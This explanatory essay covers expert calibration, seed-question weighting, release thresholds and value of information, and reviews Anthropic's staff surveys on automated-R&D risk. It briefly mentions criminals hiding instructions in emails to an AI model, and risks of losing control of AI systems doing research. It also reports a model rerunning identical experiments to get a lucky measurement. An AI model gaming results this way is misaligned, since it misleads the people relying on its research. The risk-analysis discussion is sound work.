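Training is a natural response to poor calibration. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested a commercial calibration course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three or four hours and includes repeated tests with feedback, comparisons with bets at known odds, and premortems on the trainees' own answers.

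Before and after the course, the analysts completed two kinds of tasks about city populations. In one, they judged whether 20 statements were true, such as that the New York area had more people than Tokyo in 2020, and said how confident they were. In the other, they gave ranges they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

The analysts' ranges were far too narrow before the course and much better afterwards. But on the true-or-false statements, they started out underconfident, and the course made them more so. If Kelly and Mandel had tested only the ranges, the training would have looked very effective. Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

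Getting better at judging one's own knowledge should raise confidence where it was too low and reduce it where it was too high, but these analysts became less confident on both tasks. Improvement on one task was unrelated to improvement on the other, although both were about city populations. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence without improving the analysts' insight into what they knew. The study had no untrained comparison group, and because most analysts took the second test within days, it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

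Friedman's result fits this explanation, since nearly all of his officials' improvement came from greater caution. Lowering confidence helps people who are overconfident, but *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that telling everyone to beware of overconfidence may make them underconfident, which leaves decision-makers with vaguer advice. An analyst should therefore test people's calibration before trying to correct it.

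For rare events, the meaning of "less confident" is unclear. Friedman advises officials who think something unlikely to treat its probability as closer to 40% than to 10%. That may suit the statements in his survey, but officials should not raise a 2% estimate for a catastrophic attack to 40%. Someone who doubts a low estimate should move it towards the usual rate for similar events, which may be well below 50%.

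### Scoring experts on seed questions

Roger Cooke's method, also known as the classical model, weights experts by how they do on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. The head of security testing might have to estimate, without looking it up, how many of the accounts that the company closed last year belonged to people using stolen identity documents. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe this approach as treating experts as statistical hypotheses. It works roughly like this:

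1. The analyst writes seed questions in the experts' own field, typically about 14 of them.
2. For each seed question, and for each question that the decision depends on, every expert gives a median and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time.
3. The analyst scores each expert's statistical accuracy, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.
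4. The analyst also scores how informative the answers are. Narrower ranges score higher.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off, and averages the others' answers in proportion to their scores.

Suppose an expert gives ten of these 90% ranges. If three miss the answer, her accuracy score is roughly 0.07, because a perfectly calibrated expert would miss three or more about 7% of the time. If seven miss, her score is about 0.000009. Accuracy scores can differ so much that an expert cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges, and one or two people often end up with most of the weight.

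In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (2018), Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 professional studies for clients such as governments and health agencies were statistically accurate. Expertise therefore does not guarantee calibration.

Researchers disagree more about whether the weights improve predictions. The obvious test is to compare the weighted average with one that counts every expert equally. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that the weighted average scored higher in all but one of the same 33 studies. But this test used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them, which unfairly favours the weighted average.

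Researchers can rarely check the answers to the questions that the decision depended on, because clients ask experts mainly about things that nobody can observe in time. Instead, researchers set the weights using some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Robert Clemen first did this with 14 studies, and the weights did better than equal weighting in 9, which could easily have been luck. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights, which did better in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that strong would happen about once in a thousand times.

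However, people still disagree about which average is better. On questions that were not used to set the weights, the weighted average was only about 75% as statistically accurate as the plain average. It scored higher overall because it was about twice as informative, and the overall score multiplies accuracy by informativeness. That is a worthwhile trade-off for many purposes, but someone deciding whether to release a dangerous technology may prefer a wider range that is more likely to contain the truth.

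Critics also doubt that a few seed questions can reliably measure expertise, and think unequal weights are unlikely to help much. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2015) replied that one such evaluation had ignored the extensive public data on how experts perform. He has more data than his critics, though he also invented the method and helped run many of the tests. For a panel of three or four experts, a plain average seems a reasonable default. The seed questions are still worth asking, because they can reveal an expert whose answers should get little weight.

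### The problem of the single release

All the studies above rely on large numbers of judgements. A decision about one dangerous release doesn't offer them, and the problem can be set out as an argument:

1. Calibration belongs to a set of judgements, and no single judgement has it.
2. When the probabilities are small, it takes a very large set to show whether someone is calibrated.
3. Releases that could cause a catastrophe are few.
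4. Therefore, the results of such releases cannot show whether a decision-maker's probabilities of catastrophe are calibrated.

A 2% probability of an attack allows for both an attack and no attack, so a single result can't prove the estimate wrong, but it is still evidence. If one adviser puts the chance of harm at 1% and another at 30%, harm would favour the second adviser by 30 to 1, while no harm would favour the first by only 99 to 70. A safe release is therefore weak evidence about which adviser was right, and harm, which everybody is trying to avoid, would be much stronger evidence.

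The second premise is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a decision-maker says "1%" 300 times, and we want to know whether the true rate is 3%. We would expect 3 harmful events if she is right and 9 if the true rate is 3%, but the actual number will vary by chance, approximately following a Poisson distribution. To avoid wrongly rejecting her estimate too often, we conclude that 1% was too low only if there are at least seven events. This happens about 3% of the time if she is right and about 79% of the time if the true rate is 3%.

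With fewer judgements the test becomes almost useless. In each row below, the rule keeps the chance of a wrong accusation under 5%:

| Judgements at "1%" | Events expected at 1% | Events expected at 3% | Conclude 1% was too low if events reach | Chance of detecting a true rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 | 4% |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 | 23% |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 35% |
| 300 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 79% |

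A record of releases without serious harm doesn't prove that decision-makers judged the risk accurately. If each release had a 3% chance of causing serious harm, 30 releases would still have a 40% chance of causing none.

On the third premise, a company that released a dangerous new model every month would take 25 years to reach 300 releases. Its models, safeguards and staff would have changed many times by then, so the accuracy of its early judgements would be weak evidence about the accuracy of its later ones. If the true rate of disaster were 3%, the company would also have caused about nine disasters during the test. Pooling judgements from many companies would be faster, but it would test the companies as a group rather than this chief executive.

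A better approach is to score the smaller judgements that lead up to the big one. The head of security testing built his estimate from a chain of steps, including a 25% chance that criminals who try to get past the safeguards will succeed. If he makes 20 separate forecasts at 25% and the true rate is 50%, a similar test has about a 75% chance of detecting the error. The company could collect forecasts like these from its own security tests within a few months. It would learn much less about the last step, the 5% chance that the damage is very large, because large attacks are rare.

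### Whether skill on seed questions carries over

Supporters of seed questions accept that the release itself can't test a person's calibration, but reply that other questions can. If she is well calibrated on a few hundred questions whose answers come quickly, they argue, we can expect her to be well calibrated on the question that matters, even if nobody can check it.

Some evidence suggests that people's calibration on one kind of question carries over to others. Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs who gave too narrow a range for the share index also did so for their own firms' projects. The officials Friedman studied were overconfident about both facts and forecasts, whether they gave their judgements in numbers or words. In Colson and Cooke's tests, performance on some seed questions helped predict performance on others from the same field.

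Kelly and Mandel's analysts were overconfident on one task and underconfident on another about the same subject, so the direction of a person's error can depend on how the question is asked. Skill can also depend on the field. In an early test of the classical model, experienced experts did much better than inexperienced ones on questions from their own field, but the two groups did about equally well on questions outside it. A general-knowledge quiz would therefore be a poor test of how well the head of security testing judges security questions.

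Even good seed questions in a decision-maker's own field would provide almost no test of how well he judges rare events. In the classical model, the smallest probability that an expert usually states is 5%, so with 14 seed questions a calibrated expert would expect fewer than one answer to fall below her lowest figures. Asking about events with a 1% chance would help, but by the arithmetic above the analyst would need about 300 of them.

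A chief executive who has promised investors a model also has a motive to favour releasing it, but has no such stake in the answer to a seed question. METR has doubts about the calibration of AI companies' staff. The groups known for excellent calibration, such as weather forecasters and experienced bridge players, get quick, repeated feedback on the same kind of judgement, but people who approve dangerous releases do not.

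The chief executive therefore learns more from a bad score on seed questions than from a good one. If the head of security testing gives 90% ranges that contain the answer only half the time, she has a strong reason to distrust his 2% estimate of the chance of a catastrophic attack. If his ranges contain the answer 90% of the time, she can rule out gross overconfidence about ordinary security questions, but the true chance of such an attack could still be 6%. The analyst should record the security head's score next to the 2% and check whether 6% would change the decision.

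## From a probability to a release decision

The chief executive now has an estimate of a 2% chance of the attack described in the written question if every customer gets access. To act on it, she needs to know at what probability her choice would change.

### The release threshold

To simplify the arithmetic, the analyst assumes the danger comes from a single possible flaw, a weakness in the safeguards that would lead to the attack after a release to everyone. The probability that this flaw exists is p.

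The analyst then asks the chief executive again how much she wants to avoid an attack, this time using the wording of the written question. She answers on a scale where releasing nothing is worth 0 and a harmless release to everyone is worth 100. She says she would give up the benefits of 50 harmless releases to everyone to prevent one such attack, so an attack is worth −5,000. A harmless vetted release is worth 40, because fewer office workers would get the model and the company would earn less. The head of security testing thinks that if there is a flaw, vetting would cut the chance of an attack to one in ten, which makes the expected loss in that case 500.

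The three options are then worth:

- release to everyone: 100 − 5,000p
- release to vetted customers: 40 − 500p
- no release: 0

The release threshold is the probability of harm at which two options are equally good. For release to everyone and vetted release, this means

100 − 5,000p = 40 − 500p, so p = 60 ÷ 4,500 = 1.33%

Vetted release and no release are equally good when 40 = 500p, or p = 8%. Release to everyone is therefore best when p is below 1.33%, vetted release is best between 1.33% and 8%, and no release is best above 8%.

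| Probability of a flaw | Release to everyone | Vetted release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 75 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 6% | −200 | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | −400 | −10 | 0 |

If she had not thought of vetted release, the only threshold would have been 100 ÷ 5,000 = 2%, exactly equal to the estimate. The head of security testing and the sales director could then have argued for weeks over whether the true figure was 1.9% or 2.1%. With vetted release as a third option, they don't need to settle this, because it is still the best choice even if his calibration is poor and the chance is really 6%.

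The choice depends more on how well vetting works. At p = 2%, vetted release is better than no release only if its expected loss if there is a flaw is below 40 ÷ 0.02 = 2,000, so vetting has to remove at least 60% of the danger. Vetting does little against a criminal who hides instructions in an email to a legitimate customer. If half of the danger comes from attacks like that, vetted release is worse than no release, even with p still at 2%. The analyst should spend her next hour estimating how much of the danger vetting would remove.

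### What a test is worth

An outside security firm offers to spend a month attacking the model. If there is a flaw, the firm has an 80% chance of raising the alarm. If there is none, it still has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. It is easiest to see what this means by imagining 10,000 models like this one, of which 2% have a flaw:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | 160 | 40 | 200 |
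| No flaw | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

After an alarm, the probability of a flaw is 160 ÷ 1,140, or about 14%. That is above 8%, so the company should release nothing. Without an alarm, the probability is 40 ÷ 8,860, or about 0.45%, which is low enough to release to everyone.

Given the chief executive's own values, a 14% chance of the attack is too high for any release, even though the sales director could correctly object that 86% of alarms are false.

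The plan "release to everyone only if there is no alarm" leads to a release 88.6% of the time, and 0.4% of the time the released model has a flaw that the firm missed. The plan is worth

0.886 × 100 − 0.004 × 5,000 = 88.6 − 20 = 68.6

Without the test, her best option is vetted release, worth 30. The value of information is how much seeing the result before choosing would improve her decision on average. Here it is 68.6 − 30 = 38.6, a little under two-fifths of what she would gain from a harmless release to everyone. The test is worth having if the combined loss from the firm's fee and a month's delay is smaller than that. By the same measure, a perfect test would be worth 68, because she could release to everyone in the 98% of cases where there is no flaw.

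McNamee and Celona recommend refining an analysis until the next refinement would cost more than it is worth. The chief executive can use a value like 38.6 to apply that rule before she pays for anything. But that value is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it, and the 80% is the least reliable of them.

The head of security testing reached her estimate of 2% by assuming that half of the risk comes from attacks nobody has listed. If the firm catches 80% of listed flaws but none of the unlisted ones, because it works from the same list, it catches only 40% of flaws overall. Her estimate would then be about 7.5% after an alarm and 1.34% without one. Both figures are just inside the range where vetted release is best, so she would make the same choice whatever the firm found, and the test would have no value to her.

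She should therefore ask how the firm looks for attacks that nobody has told it about, which matters more than how many testers it has. The calculation also assumes that she would act on an alarm. If she would release to everyone whatever the firm found, because of what she told investors, she would gain nothing from the delay. It would help to write down, before the firm starts, what she will do after each result.

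### The decision to seed hurricanes

The US government faced a similar decision about hurricanes in Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1983. According to NOAA, the American weather and oceans agency, aircraft dropped silver iodide into the clouds outside a hurricane's eyewall, the ring of strongest winds around its centre. Scientists expected these clouds to grow and compete with the eyewall, so that a new ring would form further out and the winds would slow. They could try this only on a storm with less than a 10% chance of approaching inhabited land within a day, according to Wikipedia's *Project Stormfury*.

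In August 1969, scientists seeded Hurricane Debbie twice. *Scientists’ Efforts To Modify Hurricanes*, a 1970 news report, says that the strongest winds fell by 31% after one seeding and 15% after the other. Officials then had to consider whether to allow seeding of a hurricane heading for the coast.

Myron Tribus, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for science and technology, wanted decision analysis to be used. In *Physical View of Cloud Seeding*, he complained that experimenters flew about half their missions without seeding, just to get randomised results. He accepted the statistics but objected to designing experiments without regard to their cost.

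*The Decision to Seed Hurricanes* (Howard, Matheson and North, 1972) considered three hypotheses: that seeding on average weakens a hurricane, has no effect, or strengthens it. It gave these probabilities of 15%, 75% and 10% before the two seeding trials on Hurricane Debbie, and 49%, 49% and 2% afterwards, based on meteorologists' judgements. Two trials on a single storm had therefore raised the odds of weakening versus no effect from 1:5 to 1:1.

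Each hypothesis came with its own probability distribution for how the winds would change over the next 12 hours, because hurricanes also strengthen and weaken naturally. Damage rises much faster than wind speed, so a 16% increase in wind nearly doubles it. For a typical hurricane, one that would cause $100 million of damage if its winds stayed the same, the combined distributions were roughly as follows:

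| Change in wind speed | Property damage ($ million) | Probability if seeded | Probability if not seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| +32% | 335.8 | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| +16% | 191.1 | 14.3% | 20.6% |
| None | 100.0 | 39.2% | 48.0% |
| −16% | 46.7 | 25.5% | 20.6% |
| −34% | 16.3 | 17.2% | 5.4% |

The expected damage was about $116 million without seeding and $94 million with it, including the small cost of the seeding. Seeding also made every level of severe damage less likely. For example, the chance of at least $191 million of damage fell from 26% to about 18%.

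As well as property damage, the analysts counted the blame officials would face if they seeded a hurricane and it then got worse, even if it would have got worse anyway. They estimated this by considering how much more damage an unseeded hurricane would have to do to be as unwelcome as a seeded one. They added 50% to the damage from a seeded storm whose winds rose by 32%, 30% if the winds rose by 16%, 5% if they stayed the same, and nothing if they fell. This raised the expected cost of seeding to about $111 million and cut its advantage over not seeding from $22 million to $5 million.

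If these costs of responsibility had been about a third higher, the calculation would have favoured not seeding the hurricane. The choice therefore depended partly on a value judgement about blame, which no experiment on clouds could settle. It is also debatable whether officials should count blame at all. Lawsuits and lost public trust do real harm, but officials who refuse to seed because they fear criticism leave people on the coast with more expected damage. The analysis at least lists the costs of responsibility separately from the expected damage, so a reader can reject one figure without recalculating the other.

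Howard, Matheson and North concluded that the government should permit hurricane seeding in an emergency and continue the experiments, which they calculated were worth more than they cost. They also argued that officials could not avoid responsibility by waiting, because a decision not to seed exposes people to a higher chance of severe damage. Similarly, a company cannot avoid responsibility by withholding a useful product, though it is easier to identify who suffers from an attack than who would have benefited from a release.

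The theory behind seeding turned out to be wrong. According to Wikipedia, later research found that most hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for silver iodide to work, and that unseeded storms often change in the way scientists had attributed to seeding. If seeding does nothing, the costs of responsibility in the 1972 study come to about $23 million for a typical storm, with no reduction in damage to offset them. This doesn't make the recommendation a bad one, since the analysts had given "no effect" a 49% chance. But it shows how heavily they had to rely on two measurements from one storm.

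In *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, the statistician Frederick Mosteller describes the study and the letters it provoked as an attempt to appraise the government's possible financial responsibilities. He thought they were still far from a substantial cost-benefit analysis for deciding how to spend research money. Such an analysis would also have to include losses in one region that offset gains in another, the cost of lawsuits and international disputes, and how much the technique might improve with further research.

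Interest in weakening hurricanes later revived. Klima and colleagues (2011) ask how sure one would need to be about the intended and unintended consequences, and about who gains and who loses, before going ahead. A release threshold would therefore have to account for more than one uncertainty. In another paper from that year, Klima and colleagues discuss pumps that bring cool water to the surface off Miami. An early assessment suggested that the pumps may be a cost-effective way to reduce wind damage, but their effect on flooding from the storm surge was less clear. A threshold based only on wind damage could mislead officials, however precise it was, because it would leave out flooding.

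### Whether one probability is enough

The hurricane analysts had at least seen their technology used, whereas the chief executive's 2% rests partly on a guess about attacks nobody has thought of. Some critics think giving a single number hides this kind of ignorance.

Lohn (2026) makes this objection about catastrophic risks from AI in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He separates randomness, such as not knowing which face of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the faces. In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have one. But you know of only one star among six sides, so the evidence for a star supports just 1/6. Only two sides are certainly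 blank, so up to 4/6 of the sides could have stars.

Lohn calls 1/6 the "belief", which is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and 4/6 the "plausibility", which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. The difference between them is "ignorance". He suggests recording three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

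Recording belief for and against an outcome separately can show what people disagree about. In one study, sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn points out that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics had much stronger evidence against it and the concerned group thought that hardly anyone knows anything. He doesn't claim that the groups thought this, since nobody asked them. If they did, more arguments for catastrophe would do little to settle the disagreement, and the groups would do better to examine the evidence that it won't happen.

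Suppose the head of security testing says the evidence for a flaw supports only 0.1%, and he can't rule out anything up to 5%. For simplicity, we can treat these as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities. But Lohn warns that belief and plausibility do not always work as limits on a probability, especially when sources conflict.

| Probability of a flaw | Release to everyone | Vetted release | No release |
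|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 39.5 | 0 |
| 5% | −150 | 15 | 0 |

Vetted release is better than no release at every probability in the range, so the chief executive can rule out no release without settling on a number. This is a stronger argument than the 2% figure alone provides, because she doesn't have to trust that figure. Release to everyone is worse than no release when the probability is above 2%.

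Vetted release is better than release to everyone if the probability is above 1.33% and worse if it is below. Her range includes both cases, so she needs a further rule to choose between the options. If she picks the option with the best worst case, she will choose vetted release, which is never worth less than 15. She could instead weight the two ends of the range, but that would turn it back into a single probability. Vetted release would then be better if the 5% end got more than about a quarter of the weight.

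Another rule comes from Truman Bewley, whose work on uncertainty without precise probabilities appears in the reading list *Decision Theory*. The rule is roughly that people should leave the status quo only for an option that is better at every probability in the range. If the company has released nothing, she should move to vetted release and stay there. But if the company had already given everyone access, the same rule would give her no reason to restrict it, because release to everyone is still the best option if the probability is 0.1%. Because the rule gives so much weight to the starting point, a company could benefit from releasing first and analysing later.

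Converting belief and plausibility back into one probability can also be dangerous. Lohn divides the certainty that the event will happen by the sum of the certainties that it will and that it won't, which leaves out ignorance. For the head of security testing, this gives 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.95), or about 0.1%, so the chief executive should release to everyone. If she instead splits the ignorance equally between flaw and no flaw, she gets 2.55% and should choose vetted release. The evidence doesn't show which conversion is right.

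Combining experts' judgements is difficult too. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both treat the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If they instead assign those remainders to there being no catastrophe, one standard method gives 4.2%, and another gives a belief of 3% with a plausibility of 32%. He admits that this variation between methods is an important shortcoming, and that experts may be no more accurate about belief and plausibility than about probability.

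A defender of single probabilities could also reply that the analysis already accounts for ignorance through the value of information. Two people may both put the chance of a flaw at 2%, one because 2% of many similar products had a flaw and the other because she has no idea what to expect. They should make the same choice if they have to choose today. But a good test of this product's design could change the second person's estimate much more, so she should be willing to pay more for it.

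That reply is convincing for choosing between options, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the 2% in a report. Lohn advises still asking for the probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The analyst can do this in a few minutes. The head of security testing might answer that his tests provide decent evidence against the listed attacks but almost no evidence about others, so the chief executive would learn which attacks she knows little about.

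### What expected value leaves out

Suppose everyone accepts the 2% and the figures on the scale. There are still reasons not to let the highest expected value decide.

Some harm is irreversible. A value of −5,000 for the attack means that 50 harmless releases would make up for it. This is easier to accept if the company will survive to make those releases and the people it harms can recover. A company that made 50 releases, each with a 2% chance of such an attack, would have a 64% chance of causing at least one. If one attack could bring down the company or permanently damage society, later releases could not make up for it.

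The obvious correction is to assign the attack a larger loss. Raising it from 5,000 to 50,000 lowers the threshold between releasing to everyone and releasing to nobody from 2% to 0.2%. But if she makes the loss infinite, every option with any chance of an attack becomes infinitely bad, and she can no longer distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-ten risk. She can avoid this problem by capping the probability instead, for instance by ruling out any option with more than a 0.1% chance of mass death. Someone still has to choose the cap and justify it to the people who would bear the risk.

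Calculations like hers also assume that the choice is final. She could widen a vetted release in the autumn if all goes well, but she could not undo an attack that followed a release to everyone. The 40 she gave vetted release doesn't include the value of being able to widen it later, so the figures probably understate how good that option is.

The sum also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. The company and its customers get the 100, while most of the loss falls on people who never agreed to take part. In the paper on risks to life that Howard and Matheson reprint, Howard imagines offering someone money to take a pill that has a small chance of killing them. A person might accept $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. In Howard's model, the payment has to rise with the chance of death, up to a maximum probability that the person will accept. The person at risk supplies these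 judgements. In the invented case, the chief executive supplies the 5,000, and a hospital patient might give a very different figure.

Howard proposed that society set a legal limit on the risk of death that one person may impose on another. A court could forbid any risk above the limit unless the person imposing it proved they had insurance to pay the damages. The damages would depend on the victims' own preferences, and Howard expected them to be much larger than the usual economic values of a life. This would give the company a reason to take outsiders' losses seriously. However, no insurer could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and damages would do little for the people killed.

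A limit on individual risk can also miss a risk to many people at once. Suppose the attack has a 2% chance of happening and would kill ten patients from a population of ten million, but nobody knows which ten. Each person's chance of dying from it is 1 in 50 million, which almost any limit would allow, even though the chance that ten people die is still 2%.

Finally, some losses have no value assigned to them. The written question doesn't cover the theft of medical records, so the calculation counts it as zero, which is surely wrong. The chief executive may be unable to say how many points a million people's privacy is worth, but the analyst can ask the easier question of how bad the theft would have to be to change her choice. At 2%, vetted release beats no release by 30 points. If vetted release added a 10% chance of such a theft, the theft would have to be worse than a loss of 300 points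 to reverse that. This is three times as bad as a harmless release to everyone is good, and she may well think the theft is worse.

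## Judgements collected before AI model releases

Real AI companies also collect judgements before releasing a model. The best documented case is a survey that Anthropic has given to some of its technical staff. It concerns the risks of AI models doing research and development by themselves, rather than the attacks in the invented case. Progress in fields such as weapons or AI might then become fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or to leave people unable to control the systems doing the work.

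Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for this danger. According to the *System Card* (2026) published with Claude Mythos Preview, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI help dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

Respondents to the staff survey answer a more concrete question, which is whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act on its own). A model that can't do the most junior research job can't do all of them, so a confident "no" is evidence that the model hasn't crossed the threshold in the first way. A "yes" is much weaker evidence that it has, since a model might match a new recruit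 and still be very bad at running a large project.

### Why the survey carried so much weight

Anthropic had already included a staff survey in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, but surveys became more important as automated tests became less informative. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, achieved at or near the top score on most tasks in one set of internal research tests. On a second set it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that the tests' designer had judged equivalent to an entry-level researcher.

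A model that fails tests like these probably can't do a researcher's job, but a model that passes may still be unable to do it, because real research takes longer and is less clearly defined than any task a computer can grade. Once every new model passes, whether or not it could replace a researcher, the result doesn't change the probability that it could.

Most of Anthropic's tests had reached this point, which researchers call saturation. The company's conclusion was therefore based mainly on what 16 staff members thought, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

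### The answers for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic included people from infrastructure and maintenance roles to make the group of 16 more representative. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. They thought the model couldn't manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities.

The respondents' estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, which would mean getting twice as much done. Research progress may have sped up by less than that, because extra research effort tends to yield less and less. If, for illustration, progress grew with the square root of effort, doubling the effort would speed up progress by only 41%, and doubling the pace would take four times the effort.

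Anthropic arrived at "none" only after a follow-up. At first, five of the 16 respondents chose an answer other than "unlikely". The company contacted those five again and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR's summary is more accurate because it counts that person separately and says that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

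Going back to respondents is good practice. If some of them had a different threshold in mind, the question failed the clarity test. People could disagree about how much new software counts as "modest", or whether a replacement has to do every part of the job.

However, Anthropic went back only to the people whose answers implied more risk. If some of the other 11 had been picturing a harder threshold, the follow-up would have missed it. A follow-up that can only reduce the number of worried people tends to understate the risk, even if everyone is honest.

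METR saw only summaries of these conversations, found no reason to think anyone had put heavy pressure on the five, and called the problem minor. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, who pointed out that only 11 of the 16 had given a strong signal at first. He worried about groupthink and social pressure among colleagues.

### METR's objections

METR also saw the survey's questions, and its main criticism is of the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was one in a million would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 49%.

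METR thought the survey's wording might also nudge staff towards answers that made the model look less capable. The title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards than the company then used, and staff read in the opening that the survey was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached that level. The heading of the most important table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

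The sample was also small. Even if 15% of the relevant staff would have said that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 people would have about a 7% chance of including none of them.

METR doubted that the staff were calibrated on this subject. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effects on their own work. It especially doubted that people who hadn't used a model for long could judge how much more the model might do with better tools.

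Anthropic's argument also had gaps that better survey answers would not have filled. The company treated AI research as an early warning for other fields because it assumed models would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of how models perform against experts in each field.

METR also argued that models could speed up research without replacing researchers. If models wrote the programs, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic replies that this is unlikely by default, because so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models that a dramatic speed-up would need either very broad abilities or extreme ability in a few core areas. The company expects its staff would notice the latter.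 This reply is plausible, but it again relies on staff impressions, and METR's doubts about calibration apply to those too.

Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating any dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

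METR's review supports Anthropic's conclusion about the model, but it doesn't show that the judgement available on the day of release was good enough, because the evidence from months of public use didn't exist yet. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, though it made no redactions.

### One answer, three decisions

Suppose the invented company had used the same scale of answers when it asked its staff whether the model had a dangerous flaw. With the chief executive's thresholds of 1.33% and 8%, three employees whose beliefs call for three different options would have given her the same answer:

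| The employee's real belief | Answer in the survey | Best option for the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Unlikely (below 50%) | Release to everyone |
| 4% | Unlikely (below 50%) | Vetted release |
| 20% | Unlikely (below 50%) | No release |

If she read "unlikely" as permission to release to everyone and the 20% was right, her choice would be worth −900 on her scale, compared with 0 for releasing nothing.

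METR recommended adding an answer such as "very unlikely (below 1%)", or letting people state any percentage. A "below 1%" box would happen to suit the invented company, because anyone who ticked it would be giving an estimate below the 1.33% threshold. But the chief executive still could not tell from an answer between 1% and 50% whether to vet her customers or release nothing. She would do better to set the boundaries between boxes at her own thresholds.

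Anthropic's survey differs from this example because it was about a capability, and a capability doesn't always lead to harm. Suppose a model able to replace junior researchers would lead to a catastrophe one time in ten. An answer of "below 50%" for the capability would then imply a probability below 5% for the catastrophe. Given her values, the chief executive could rule out the option of releasing nothing, but she still couldn't choose between the other two.

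The one-in-ten figure is a hypothetical to illustrate the arithmetic, and a company would need a real estimate of this second step.

In its February report, Anthropic says that the probabilities for this danger are difficult to assess and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood.

### From Mythos Preview to the August report

Anthropic surveyed 18 people for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, published on 7 April 2026. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Four others gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as they had after such discussions for Opus 4.6, but it did not do so this time.

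Publishing the first answers is an improvement, because readers can judge them for themselves. But Anthropic discounted them by guessing the result of a conversation that nobody had. At face value, the answers are not especially low. Count the one person as 100% and the four as 50%, and assume that the other 13 all meant 0%. The average is then

(1 × 100% + 4 × 50% + 13 × 0%) ÷ 18 ≈ 17%

If the 13 had meant 49%, the average would be 52%. Anthropic correctly called the results consistent with the model not being a replacement, but they were also consistent with a sizeable chance that it would soon become one.

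By this time Anthropic's main evidence had shifted from the survey to its own daily use of the model. The model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgement, and Anthropic concedes that its basis is hard to make clear to outsiders.

The card gives some examples instead. In one, Mythos Preview wrote a technical tutorial that contained four separate factual errors, and the user kept finding mistakes even after asking it twice to check the facts. In another, it ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. These are serious faults in a researcher, but Anthropic looked specifically for cases where the model fell short, so the examples don't show how often it did.

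Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview had improved on earlier models by more than expected from the previous trend. The company attributed this to causes other than AI help with research, but was less confident in its overall conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, reports that the company did not survey staff again for that model, though another survey might have shown how their opinions were changing. Anthropic reasoned that the earlier conclusions still applied because Opus 4.8 was less capable than Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview 158.3. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 made a similar comparison with a model called Claude Fable 5.

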